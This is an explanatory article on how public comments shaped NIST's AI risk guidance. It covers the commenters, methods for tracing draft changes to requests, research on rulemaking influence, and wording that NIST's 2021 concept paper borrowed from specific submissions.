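# Which Public Comments Changed US Federal AI Risk Guidance

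## What federal AI risk guidance is and how the public comments on it

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement, technical standards and guidelines. It is not a regulator and cannot fine companies for ignoring its advice. Since 2021 it has drafted three documents on how organisations should handle the risks of AI. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF, version 1.0, January 2023) is general guidance for anyone who builds or uses an AI system. The generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1, July 2024) applies that framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. The misuse guidance (NIST AI 800-1, a draft) covers the harm that people might do with foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. NIST published drafts of all three for public comment, and companies,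 campaign groups, academics and private individuals asked for changes.

### What Congress told NIST to write

The framework began with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. Congress gave NIST's director two years to work with public and private organisations on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", and required periodic updates. NIST had to offer methods for developing trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks. It also had to define properties including safety, security, privacy, fairness and bias, provide case studies, and incorporate "industry best practices". It could not require anyone to use a particular product.

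Most later commenters could base their arguments on something in that list. A civil-rights group could cite fairness and bias, a group worried about dangerous models could cite safety, and a company could cite industry practice. Congress did not mention catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of very great harm to society that people often judge improbable. Anyone who wanted it in the framework had to argue that it belonged under a broader heading.

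The generative AI profile and the misuse guidance came later, under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. A president can cancel such an order alone, and NIST marks this one as rescinded on 20 January 2025. The framework itself is based on the statute, though the White House told NIST in July 2025 to revise it. Since September 2026, federal agencies have been required to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that this change leaves the legal definitions as they are for now.

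### Why anyone cares about voluntary guidance

Some companies find the advice useful. Bhavin Shah, chief executive of the AI company Moveworks, told a House committee that his firm follows many of NIST's recommendations, according to News From The States. One executive's testimony is weak evidence of how widely companies use the framework, and its wording matters more for legal reasons.

State legislators have begun to write laws that direct AI developers to voluntary frameworks, including the AI RMF. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes this as a way to bring non-binding technical standards into legal requirements. In Congress, a bill proposed by Representative Ted Lieu (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require federal agencies to use the framework for their own AI. Private customers can also make NIST's recommendations binding on a supplier by writing the AI RMF into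 a contract.

Courts and regulators may also use NIST's text as a measure of reasonable care. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients that a more recent NIST draft, on AI and cybersecurity, could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. If the firm is right, a commenter who gets a sentence into NIST guidance, or keeps one out, may be helping to set a standard that regulators or courts later enforce.

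### The four functions, and what a profile adds

NIST divides the AI RMF into two parts. The first discusses risk in general and describes the characteristics of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, explainability, and fairness with harmful biases managed. The second part, the Core, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST splits each function into categories and subcategories, which describe results for an organisation to achieve.

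Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge letters. Under the govern function, which covers the hospital's whole approach to AI, the hospital decides who answers for the system and who may switch it off. The other three functions apply to the letter-writing system itself. Under map, staff describe which patients will receive the letters, which doctors will check them, and what could happen if a letter gives the wrong dose. Under measure, they count the errors in a sample of letters and check whether the letters for some groups of patients are worse. The hospital decides how many errors are too many. Under manage, staff act on what they found, perhaps by limiting the system to routine cases or by dropping it.

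A profile adds some detail that the general text leaves out, for one technology or sector. The generative AI profile would give the same hospital a list of risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, such as false statements that sound confident, and numbered steps for dealing with them. NIST calls these steps suggested actions and arranges them under the four functions.

Even so, some readers wanted much more detail. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) advised developers of the most capable models to start from the AI RMF's functions. They also wanted NIST or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to decide which of the framework's categories mattered most for such models, and they wanted a catalogue of specific safety and security measures. They knew of no AI equivalent to NIST's cybersecurity catalogue, which has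 about 1,000 entries.

### From first questions to final text

NIST usually asks for public input before it writes a draft. It does this through a request for information, in which an agency publishes questions that anyone may answer. NIST's request on the AI RMF appeared in the Federal Register (2021), the government's official journal, on 29 July 2021. NIST asked, among other things, what organisations find hardest about managing AI risk and which characteristics of trustworthiness were missing from its list. The notice already described the framework as voluntary, "non-prescriptive" and neutral between legal systems, so commenters who wanted firm requirements were arguing against the plan from the start.

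Respondents at first had three weeks, until 19 August. NIST (2021) then extended the deadline to 15 September and planned an October workshop where people could help outline the framework. The responses and the workshop informed a concept paper, a short description of the intended approach, and NIST (2021) took comments on it over the winter.

A full draft followed on 17 March 2022. Commenters send NIST submissions, usually by email, and one submission may contain dozens of requests for specific changes. NIST also held a second workshop during the comment period, with a day on harmful bias. It said feedback received by 29 April "will be incorporated" into the next draft. NIST could not keep that promise literally, because commenters often want opposite things. The opening note in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) described the second draft, released in August, as incorporating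 "the constructive feedback received", which leaves NIST to judge what was constructive. Written comments on that draft were due on 29 September, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* (2022), and a third workshop followed in October. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, a few weeks after Congress's two-year deadline.

A request left out of the framework may still influence another NIST document. NIST publishes a companion Playbook of practical advice, and in March 2022 it said it would also use comments on the framework to prepare the Playbook. It also keeps a Roadmap of future research and guidance. Someone who checks only the next draft of the framework will miss requests that NIST moved to the Playbook or the Roadmap.

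The generative AI profile had a shorter process. NIST issued a request for information in December 2023 and published only one draft before the final text. NIST (2024) asked for comments by 2 June 2024 and did not accept confidential ones. The final profile came out 54 days after that deadline, according to the dates on the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST has published two drafts of the misuse guidance.

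| Document | Released | Comments due |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF: request for information | 29 July 2021 | 15 September 2021 (originally 19 August) |
| AI RMF: concept paper | 14 December 2021 | 25 January 2022 |
| AI RMF: first draft | 17 March 2022 | 29 April 2022 |
| AI RMF: second draft | 18 August 2022 | 29 September 2022 |
| AI RMF: version 1.0 | 26 January 2023 | Final text |
| Request for information under the 2023 executive order | 21 December 2023 | 2 February 2024 |
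| Generative AI profile: draft | 29 April 2024 | 2 June 2024 |
| Generative AI profile: final text | 26 July 2024 | Final text |
| Misuse guidance: first draft | 26 July 2024 | 9 September 2024 |
| Misuse guidance: second draft | 15 January 2025 | 15 March 2025 |

Written submissions were only one way to reach NIST's staff. NIST also credits discussions at public forums and "many small group meetings" in the executive summary of version 1.0. A remark in a small meeting leaves no written submission to compare with the next draft.

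### Whether NIST has to explain itself

An agency must follow stricter procedures when it makes a binding regulation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, the agency ordinarily publishes a proposal, takes written comments and issues the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The Supreme Court wrote in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015) that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments", though the Act itself mentions only consideration. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, shows how judges added the duty to respond, at first as part of asking whether an agency had reasoned properly. A court may therefore strike down a rule if the agency left a serious objection unanswered.

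These requirements do not apply to the AI RMF. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in the same opinion that Congress exempted general statements of policy and rules that merely interpret the law, unless another statute provides otherwise. NIST's framework is even further from a binding rule than those, because it binds nobody and interprets no regulation. When Congress ordered the framework, it required NIST to collaborate with outside organisations but did not specifically require it to respond to their comments.

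One other candidate is the *Final Bulletin for Agency Good Guidance Practices* (2007), a set of instructions to agencies from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees budgets and regulation. The bulletin called for public comment and a published response when guidance is "economically significant", which broadly means that it can reasonably be expected to have an annual effect of $100 million or more, or to do material harm to the economy or a sector of it. Voluntary guidance can still qualify, because OMB accepted that companies may change their conduct in response to guidance that does not bind them.

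So a commenter could argue that the AI RMF, if enough companies adopt it, is economically significant and that NIST owes the public a response. The argument has some basis but looks weak. OMB described the category as "relatively narrow", and when NIST invited comments on the generative AI profile, it cited the 2023 executive order and the statute that sets out its general functions, not the bulletin. President Trump issued a broader order on guidance documents in 2019, but the White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) treats that order as no longer in effect.

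The most plausible reading is that NIST owed commenters roughly what it had promised them. In the 2021 notice, it promised to consider every relevant response that met its conditions and to publish those that arrived on time, but not to answer them. A group that asked for a change to the AI RMF therefore mostly has to look for it in the next draft, whereas with a binding rule it could look up the agency's reply and see the reason for a refusal.

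But a duty to respond would not have made officials give all commenters equal attention. Levin describes work by the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg, who concluded that even in binding rulemaking, officials attend most closely to industry and other experienced, repeat participants.

### Who writes to NIST

NIST (2024) lists 82 submissions on the draft generative AI profile. Judging by the names, roughly half came from companies and trade associations, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the American Bankers Association, the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente, and a coalition of music publishers and record labels. Their interests differ, and a record label, for example, may want the opposite of what an AI developer wants.

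Nine submissions came from frontier-safety groups, which are concerned mainly with severe risks from the most capable AI systems. These included METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about those risks. There were fewer civil-rights groups, whose main concerns are discrimination, privacy and the rights of people affected by AI. Among them were the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Queer in AI, and the National Fair Housing Alliance, which wrote jointly with the National Community Reinvestment Coalition. Universities such as Stanford and Johns Hopkins also sent comments, as did about a dozen individuals, one of them anonymous. A few commenters fit none of these categories, such as the attorney general of Tennessee, who wrote with 13 states.

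Other commenters fit two categories. Conjecture is an AI company, but it has also warned publicly of catastrophic risk and is one of the nine above. The University of California, Berkeley is an academic institution, but its Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity wrote its own risk profile for general-purpose AI, which Ee and colleagues recommend to frontier developers. The Data & Society Research Institute does academic work on many of the questions that civil-rights groups raise. Any count by category depends on such judgements, and the groups are so small that moving one or two names noticeably changes the counts.

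NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists a broad mix of commenters from 2022, including health insurers, carmakers and the machine-learning researcher Aleksander Madry. Some organisations commented at every stage. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies, responded to the request for information, the concept paper and both drafts of the framework. In its comments on the second draft, the association said it was happy to see some of its earlier feedback in the text. This is the association's own account of its success, and testing it requires comparing what the association asked for with what NIST changed.

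## How a change in a draft can be traced to a comment

Comparing drafts can show whether a commenter such as the Information Technology Industry Council got the change it wanted, but there is rarely enough evidence to establish whether its comment caused the change.

### From submissions to requests

The researcher first splits each submission into separate requests, because a whole submission is too large a unit to score. For example, a trade association may send twenty pages that praise one section, object to a definition and propose three new examples, and NIST may accept one example and ignore everything else.

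*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used language models to do something similar with 42.3 million comments on US federal regulations. One example is a comment from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) on the Department of Homeland Security's 2019 plan to exempt its records on insider threats from parts of the Privacy Act. The software split the comment into five claims. Three concern particular exemptions, such as one that could stop people from seeing or correcting their own records, and a researcher could look these up in the final rule. The other two are general claims that the rule risks violating the Fourth Amendment and that it expands the department's disregard for its employees' rights. No single passage in the final rule would show whether the department had accepted these two.

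Some specific complaints don't request a change. *Argument Identification in Public Comments from eRulemaking* (Eidelman and Grom, 2019) sorts the arguments in comments into types, and it separates requests for clarification, such as a request that a rule apply only to new construction, from complaints that the wording is confusing. A complaint of this kind proposes no remedy, so almost any rewrite of the passage could be counted as a success. It is safer to count these complaints separately from requests.

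The size of requests also matters. If a company asks for 50 small corrections and gets 40, while a civil-rights group asks for one new chapter and gets nothing, the company's 80% success rate exaggerates its effect on the document. Small requests probably succeed more often. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on regulations with large economic effects, reports that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Comments that asked only for clearer language led to changes more than half the time, and substantive comments did so significantly less often.

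### Lining up the drafts

Next, the researcher matches each passage in the old draft with its counterpart in the new one. Unmatched passages are deletions if they come from the old draft and additions if they come from the new one. Software can do the first round of matching, but a person has to check the results because agencies renumber sections, merge paragraphs and move sentences. For example, if NIST combines two suggested actions into one, a program may report a deletion even though no content was removed.

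The researcher then looks for each request in the aligned text and in companion documents such as the Playbook and the Roadmap, and records the outcome. Suppose a group asks NIST to add this sentence to the framework: "Record near misses, and tell the people affected within 30 days."

| Outcome | What NIST did with the request | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Made the whole change, in whatever words | The next draft tells organisations to record near misses and to inform the people affected within 30 days |
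| Partly adopted | Made some of the change, or a weaker version | The next draft tells organisations to record near misses but not to inform anyone |
| Moved to another document | Put the advice somewhere else | The Playbook contains the advice and the framework does not |
| Not adopted | Made no such change anywhere | Neither document mentions near misses |

An outcome describes only the text, not why NIST changed it. A separate grade rates how strong the evidence is that the request led to the change.

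| Evidence grade | What ties the change to the request | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged by NIST | NIST attributes the change to comments | NIST writes that it added advice on near misses because commenters asked for it |
| Matching wording | The new text shares distinctive words with the request | The phrase "tell the people affected within 30 days" appears in the next draft |
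| Matching substance only | The new text has the same meaning in other words | The next draft advises organisations to "log events that could have caused harm" |
| No trace | Nothing new resembles the request | The next draft has no advice of this kind |

Matching wording is good evidence only if the words are unusual. "Near miss" is a standard term in aviation and medicine, and NIST's staff could have picked it up elsewhere. The 30-day limit would be more convincing, but a researcher should still check whether it appears in the old draft, the other submissions, or any published standard that the group and NIST might both have copied.

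The grades resemble the labels that Spangher and colleagues use for binding rules: directly taken up, responsive (the agency deals with the substance in its own words), topic only, and opposed. Their results suggest that people should check such labels when software assigns them. In a blind review of a sample, people confirmed 80% of the cases that the model had labelled as directly taken up, or 86% if close paraphrases count.

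### Scoring similarity

With dozens of submissions and hundreds of passages, comparing every pair by eye would be tedious. A simple score can find the pairs worth reading. The score is the similarity between a request and the new passage, minus the similarity between the request and the old passage. A positive score means that the new passage is more similar to the request than the old one was.

The usual measure is cosine similarity. In its simplest form, the researcher turns each text into a list of numbers that records how often each word occurs, and then computes

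cosine similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

A · B is the sum, over every word, of its count in A times its count in B. The length |A| is the square root of the sum of A's squared counts. With word counts, the fraction ranges from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). If no word occurs twice in either text, the top of the fraction is the number of shared words and the bottom is the square root of the product of the two texts' word totals.

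In an invented example, the old draft reads "Developers should test models". A commenter asks for "Independent experts should test models before any public release", and the new draft reads "Developers should let independent experts test models before release".

| Request compared with | Shared words | Calculation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old passage | 3 | 3 / √(9 × 4) | 0.50 |
| New passage | 7 | 7 / √(9 × 9) | 0.78 |

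The score is 0.78 − 0.50 = 0.28, so the text has moved towards the request. But the score can also be positive when NIST does the opposite of what the commenter wanted. If NIST had written "Developers need not let independent experts test models before release", six of the sentence's ten words would also appear in the nine-word request. The similarity would be 6 / √90, or 0.63, and the score would be 0.13. The score can also be wrong for deletion requests. If a commenter quotes a sentence and asks NIST to delete it, the comment closely resembles the old text, so the score is negative if NIST agrees.

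Better software compares texts using numbers from a language model instead of word counts, so it treats "test" and "evaluate" as similar. This does not solve the problem. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, used such a method on Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules. They treated a similarity of at least 0.95 between a proposed and a final requirement as no change, 0.85 to 0.95 as a light edit, 0.55 to 0.85 as a substantive change, and anything lower as a deletion. They then read 150 pairs without seeing the software's labels and judged for each whether a regulated company would have to behave differently.

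The two readers agreed well on which changes were light edits and which were substantive, at 0.82 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The software's agreement with them was 0.14. In the group of requirements most important to the analysis, replacing the software's labels with human labels reduced the number of light edits from 58 to 15. Changing one word, such as "should" to "may", can matter a great deal but hardly affects the similarity score. The score is therefore useful for finding candidates, but a person has to assign the outcome.

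### Why adoption is not influence

Even if the alignment is perfect and every outcome is correct, it does not follow that the commenters caused the changes they wanted, because NIST's staff revise drafts for their own reasons and some of those revisions will match a commenter's request. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a related warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule suiting one group's preferences does not by itself show that the group captured the agency.

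A researcher needs to estimate how often NIST makes such changes when nobody requests them. Suppose commenters request 200 changes and NIST makes 80 of them, or 40%. The researcher also lists 200 comparable changes that nobody requested and finds that NIST made 50 of those, or 25%. If the two lists are comparable, NIST would have made about 50 of the 80 requested changes anyway, so only the other 30, or 15 percentage points, can be credited to the requests. The researcher can't tell from this calculation which 30 they were, so no individual group can use it to claim credit for a particular change.

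Comparable changes are hard to find. The baseline could use changes that people requested for a similar document but not for this one, or changes to similar passages that drew no comments. With either baseline, 15 points may be too high, because commenters tend to object to unclear or controversial passages, which staff might have rewritten anyway. It could instead be too low if a request leads NIST to rethink a whole section, because NIST may then make several changes that nobody asked for, and those raise the baseline.

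Fan and Yao made a comparison of this kind, but they counted all revisions, not just those that commenters wanted. They followed 12,243 proposed requirements in EPA rules. The agency revised 69.0% of those that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. When they compared requirements within the same rule, the association was smaller and inconclusive, with the odds of revision 1.54 times as high for the much-discussed requirements (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87). Comments may have a modest effect that the data were too sparse to show, or contentious rules may attract both comments and revisions.

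Fan and Yao matched comments to only 684 of the requirements, while the EPA revised more than 6,000. Even if the EPA had revised all 684, about nine in ten of its revisions would have been to text that no matched comment addressed.

### Other explanations for a change

Several groups often ask for the same change. If nine submissions request a definition and NIST adds it, a researcher can attribute the addition to the request but can't tell how much each submission contributed. The number of groups may itself have persuaded NIST, particularly if the groups differ from one another. Maraam Dwidar, who discussed her research in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, finds that agencies respond more to coalitions of diverse organisations.

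The groups are also not always independent of each other. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched donations from corporate foundations with comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. In the year after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the company also commented on, and its comments were closer in content to the company's. An official may therefore count one interest as two supporters, whether the company bought the nonprofit's opinion or funded a group that already agreed with it.

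Off-the-record conversations, such as those in NIST's small meetings, are harder to trace. A submission may only repeat what its author had already told the staff in person. Some lobbying even comes before the first draft. In a 2012 article on *ex parte* lobbying, or private contact with officials, the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee argues that interest groups often influence US rules at that stage, both by getting subjects onto an agency's agenda and by keeping them off it. If a group keeps a subject out of the first draft, comparing drafts will not reveal its influence.

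Staff may also have agreed with the commenter from the start. NIST's AI researchers read the same papers as the commenters, and may have planned a change before anyone requested it. Agency staff can also anticipate objections. Devin Judge-Lord, who studies how environmental justice groups affect regulation, found that when an agency had already addressed environmental justice in its draft, rules with more comments were less likely to change. He attributes this to the agency having expected public scrutiny and settled its position beforehand. A researcher who looks only for changes would count the groups' later comments as failures, although the groups may already have influenced the draft.

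Before an agency issues an important regulation, OMB reviews it on the president's behalf and may order changes. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee 2019) reports that the text of highly contentious rules changed by 18% on average during this final review between 2005 and 2011. Because the review happens after the public comment period, comparing the proposed and final rules doesn't separate its effects from those of the comments. Lobbyists also try to influence the review. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee 2015) covers more than 1,500 regulations and reports that lobbying was associated with change at this stage. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

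A change that matches a company's request may come from a White House instruction to NIST rather than from the company's comment. The company may have lobbied for that instruction, or may only have guessed what the White House wanted.

Requests to keep a passage are harder to trace, because a successful one leaves the text unchanged, and much text survives revision anyway. The counts in *DOCKET* show that about 49% of proposed provisions reached the final rule unaltered. A group that asked an agency to keep ten provisions picked at random could therefore expect about five to survive, even if its request had no effect. Explicit support does not seem to protect a passage much. Fan and Yao found that the EPA revised 68.3% of the requirements that at least one commenter supported and 62.3% of those that at least one opposed, a difference that could easily be chance.

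Unchanged text is better evidence that comments defending it had influence when other commenters asked NIST to remove it. If three companies wanted a passage deleted, two civil-rights groups defended it and NIST kept it, the groups got the result they wanted in a real dispute, though NIST may have kept the passage for other reasons.

### What studies of binding rules have found

Political scientists have studied these problems for about three decades, nearly always in binding regulations. They agree that comments sometimes change rules, but disagree about how often and about whether business has disproportionate influence.

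In an early study, Marissa Golden (1998) read the comments on 11 proposed rules at three agencies and did not find that business had undue influence. Yackee and Yackee (2006) used a larger sample, over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters influenced the final rules but other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments. Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, also from 2006, uses 40 rules and 1,444 comments to show that congressional attention limits what interest groups can achieve. The comments had to be read by hand and the samples are small, so a few unusual rules could account for part of the disagreement.

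Bertrand and colleagues used text analysis instead of reading the comments, which let them cover 16,008 comments by 892 large companies. They measured how closely each company's comment resembled the agency's published discussion of its final rule. When a nonprofit that had recently received money from the company also commented, the resemblance was greater and the agency was more likely to cite the company. This is good evidence that the agency paid more attention to the company, but weaker evidence that the comment changed what the rule requires, because an agency can discuss a comment at length and then reject it.

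Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023, in which roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping their freedom to decide. An acknowledgement is therefore useful evidence only if the agency also states that it changed something.

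Spangher and colleagues found that agencies adopted the wording of 74% of the comments they said they agreed with and 2.6% of those they disagreed with. Among comments on existing provisions that an agency modified, the agency took wording directly from 10.8% and addressed the substance of another 11.8% in its own words. For newly added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%. These last four figures exclude comments on text that stayed the same and include no baseline for changes that would have happened anyway, so they are not success rates for comments in general.

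For civil-rights groups, the closest parallel is Judge-Lord's work on environmental justice, the movement against placing pollution and other hazards disproportionately on poor and minority communities. *Making Policy About Distributive Justice* (Judge-Lord 2022) compared 13,179 pairs of draft and final rules from 40 agencies and found that final rules more often changed to address environmental justice concerns when groups raised them. But an agency can address a concern merely by adding a paragraph about it. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, for which he hand-coded a random sample of 182 rulemakings, found that community groups and tribal governments were among the least likely to get the substantive policies they demanded. Change was more likely when public interest law organisations raised the issue. So if a group asked for a specific safeguard and a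 NIST draft only adds a mention of fairness or civil rights, that should count as partial adoption at most.

Some newer work suggests that the quality of a comment matters more than the power of its author. Kinnard (2026) examined comments from members of Congress on rules the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed between 2010 and 2022. The commission was no more responsive to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to other members, but it was more responsive to better comments. If quality does matter more, groups with lawyers and technical staff will still do better, even when officials treat every commenter fairly.

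### What carries over to voluntary guidance

Very little of this research concerns documents like the AI RMF. In her 2019 review, Yackee calls policymaking through guidance documents an area "largely unknown to the political science discipline". The closest study, by Tran and colleagues, covers 2,664 comments on 40 federal notices about AI, including requests for information that led to guidance. They measured the evidence commenters supplied but not how agencies used it. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil-society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. If companies turn out to have had more success with NIST, they probably did not get it by citing more evidence.

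The research on business influence probably applies least well to the AI RMF, because the incentives differ. A detailed comment on a binding rule may be the first step towards a lawsuit, but that threat hardly applies to the AI RMF. But voluntary guidance achieves nothing unless organisations choose to use it, so NIST's staff have a reason to write something that companies will accept. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

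There is also less evidence to work with. Bertrand and colleagues and Spangher and colleagues both relied on agencies' published replies to comments. Without such replies, the grade "acknowledged by NIST" will be rare, and most findings will depend on wording or substance. Automated methods may also work less well, because Spangher and colleagues could extract usable text from about 71% of comments overall but only 43% of those sent to NIST, the lowest share of any agency they list.

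The draft generative AI profile drew few enough submissions that one person can read them all, which makes tracing changes a little easier. But too few frontier-safety and civil-rights groups wrote in for a reliable statistical comparison between them. If one group gets three of its ten requests and another gets five, the difference could easily be luck. Individual cases with distinctive wording will usually be more informative than success rates.

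### What a drafting body can disclose

A body that drafts voluntary advice can explain its revisions even if no law requires it to. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked three experts to lead a report on how the state should govern advanced AI. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments and received more than 60 submissions. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), has a chapter on the feedback and what the group changed.

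The chapter groups the comments into points that needed clarifying, criticisms of each section, and topics outside the report's scope. It also lists the main revisions section by section. NIST published a summary of responses in 2021, before it had a draft to revise, so that summary could not list changes alongside comments.

For example, the draft discussed whether laws should apply to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, the total computation used in training. Some commenters called such thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly. In the final version, the group strengthened its criticism of thresholds that rely on training compute alone. This change matches, in substance, at least part of what the critics of thresholds asked for.

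This revision can still be linked only loosely to the comments, because Bommasani and colleagues attribute their revisions as a whole to further review, feedback and the rapid pace of change in the field, and do not connect this one to any particular comment. Other revisions match the comments less closely. Several commenters complained that the draft lacked precise definitions of terms such as "adverse event" and "incident". Possibly in response, the group put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition so that officials would not be overwhelmed by reports. That advice is related to the complaint but does not supply the missing definitions.

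The group wrote that it "maintains different views" on many of the criticisms, but it mostly did not explain why it rejected them. It named no commenters, because its feedback form had led them to expect privacy. Readers can see that academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of the submissions, but they can't tell which of them asked for which changes unless a commenter published its own response.

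An agency can go further and cite individual comments, as the Federal Communications Commission did by identification number when it repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017. A researcher later used these numbers to recover about 1,200 links between comments and responses. Spangher and colleagues call such citations uncommon. NIST would have faced fewer obstacles than the California group, since it publishes submissions with their authors' names.

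## The first responses and the concept paper, 2021 to early 2022

NIST had no draft when it published its request for information in July 2021, so respondents could shape the first one. The request had 12 numbered topics. It listed eight characteristics of trustworthy AI, including accuracy, privacy, safety and the mitigation of harmful bias, and three principles: transparency, fairness and accountability. NIST also supplied a form with columns for comments and requested changes, though some respondents sent letters instead.

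By October NIST had counted 106 responses, and the trade publication MeriTalk described a few of them. NASA wanted cloud providers to opt customers out by default, to prevent accidental leaks of their data. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton offered its own risk framework as a model, and Deloitte advised NIST to reuse principles from its cybersecurity and privacy frameworks. NIST later gave the AI RMF a structure similar to those two frameworks, but it had written both and would probably have done this without Deloitte's advice.

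NIST published a summary of the responses and discussed them at a workshop from 19 to 21 October. It also released a short draft paper, *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), which it said it had developed "to address and build on" the responses. One of the paper's aims was to clarify how characteristics differ from principles, because respondents had found the distinction unclear. This is a rare case of a change that NIST tied to comments, although it did not name the commenters. Those who had raised the point included the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, and a group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley.

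### Who wrote the passage on catastrophe

NIST confused the same two respondents in its summary. In an endnote, it credits the U.S. Chamber of Commerce with a passage on catastrophe that cites Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But the Chamber's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Request for Information* (2021) does not mention Posner, Bostrom or catastrophe. The Chamber wanted a flexible, voluntary framework that concentrated for now on "specific and concrete harms, like unlawful discrimination".

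The passage is on the seventh page of UC Berkeley's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2021). It uses Posner's definition of a catastrophe as an event that people think very unlikely, but that would do harm so great and sudden that it would seem cut off from everything before it. It also draws on Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković for the idea of a global catastrophic risk, which might involve millions of deaths or trillions of dollars in losses. The summary's next endnote has the opposite mistake: it credits Berkeley with words about "safe, ethical, and effective" AI from the Chamber's submission. NIST evidently switched the two notes.

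The mistake in the summary makes the main US business lobby look like a supporter of planning for AI catastrophes, so support for the idea looks much broader than the submissions justify. This matters because agencies tend to respond more to diverse coalitions, as Dwidar found. Apart from Berkeley, the respondents who raised catastrophic risk included the Future of Life Institute and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that wanted the framework to cover more extreme risks from future systems. Both organisations exist largely to work on such risks.

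Berkeley and the Future of Life Institute both proposed adding "generality", meaning how wide a range of tasks a system can perform, to the characteristics that affect trustworthiness. Both also quoted the same two passages from NIST's request to argue that developers can't foresee every use of a general system. They had probably discussed their submissions with each other, so the two comments may not be independent. NIST did not adopt the proposal in its next text.

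### Sentences that NIST reused

That text was NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), an eight-page outline released on 14 December. NIST said the outline incorporated input from the responses and the workshop. It named no respondents, but some can be identified from the wording.

Two sentences on catastrophic risk in the overview closely follow the first comment in the Future of Life Institute's submission, filed by Jared Brown, its senior adviser for government affairs. Two 20-word stretches match Brown (2021) word for word. NIST made small edits, most of which softened the passage.

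| Brown's comment | NIST's concept paper |
|---|---|
| "One of the greatest challenges in managing AI risks" | "An example" of the challenges peculiar to AI |
| "catastrophic or even existential risks to society" | "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks to society" |
| "should incorporate two lenses" | "should consider" |
| "proactively ensure the alignment of evermore powerful advanced or general AI systems" | "ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems" |

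Alignment here means making a system pursue the goals people intend. NIST removed the word "existential", which describes risks that threaten humanity's survival.

In the same overview, NIST also used a sentence from the Chamber's submission about how a voluntary framework can protect trust in AI and leave "flexibility for innovation". It kept 27 words in a row, and replaced "consensus" with "consensus-driven" and "with" with "along with".

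The Berkeley researchers had recommended that a diverse, multidisciplinary team "representing multiple departments of the organization" identify risks together with a similarly diverse set of outsiders. The concept paper has a note recommending the same thing in nearly the same words, except that it says outsiders should "ideally" be included. Berkeley cited guidance from Microsoft and the Project Management Institute for the practice, so NIST could have taken the idea from elsewhere, but the wording probably came from Berkeley.

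Coincidence can't explain shared runs of 20 or 27 words. Another respondent may have sent NIST the same sentences, but without a statement from NIST, the evidence that these submissions supplied the text is about as strong as it could be. It is weaker evidence that they changed anyone's mind, since NIST's staff may already have planned to mention catastrophic risk.

The two long borrowings also differ in importance. NIST had announced in July that the framework would be voluntary and consensus-driven, so borrowing the Chamber's sentence committed it to nothing new. Congress had not mentioned catastrophic risk, but NIST used Brown's sentences to include it on the first page of its outline, next to the alignment of advanced AI.

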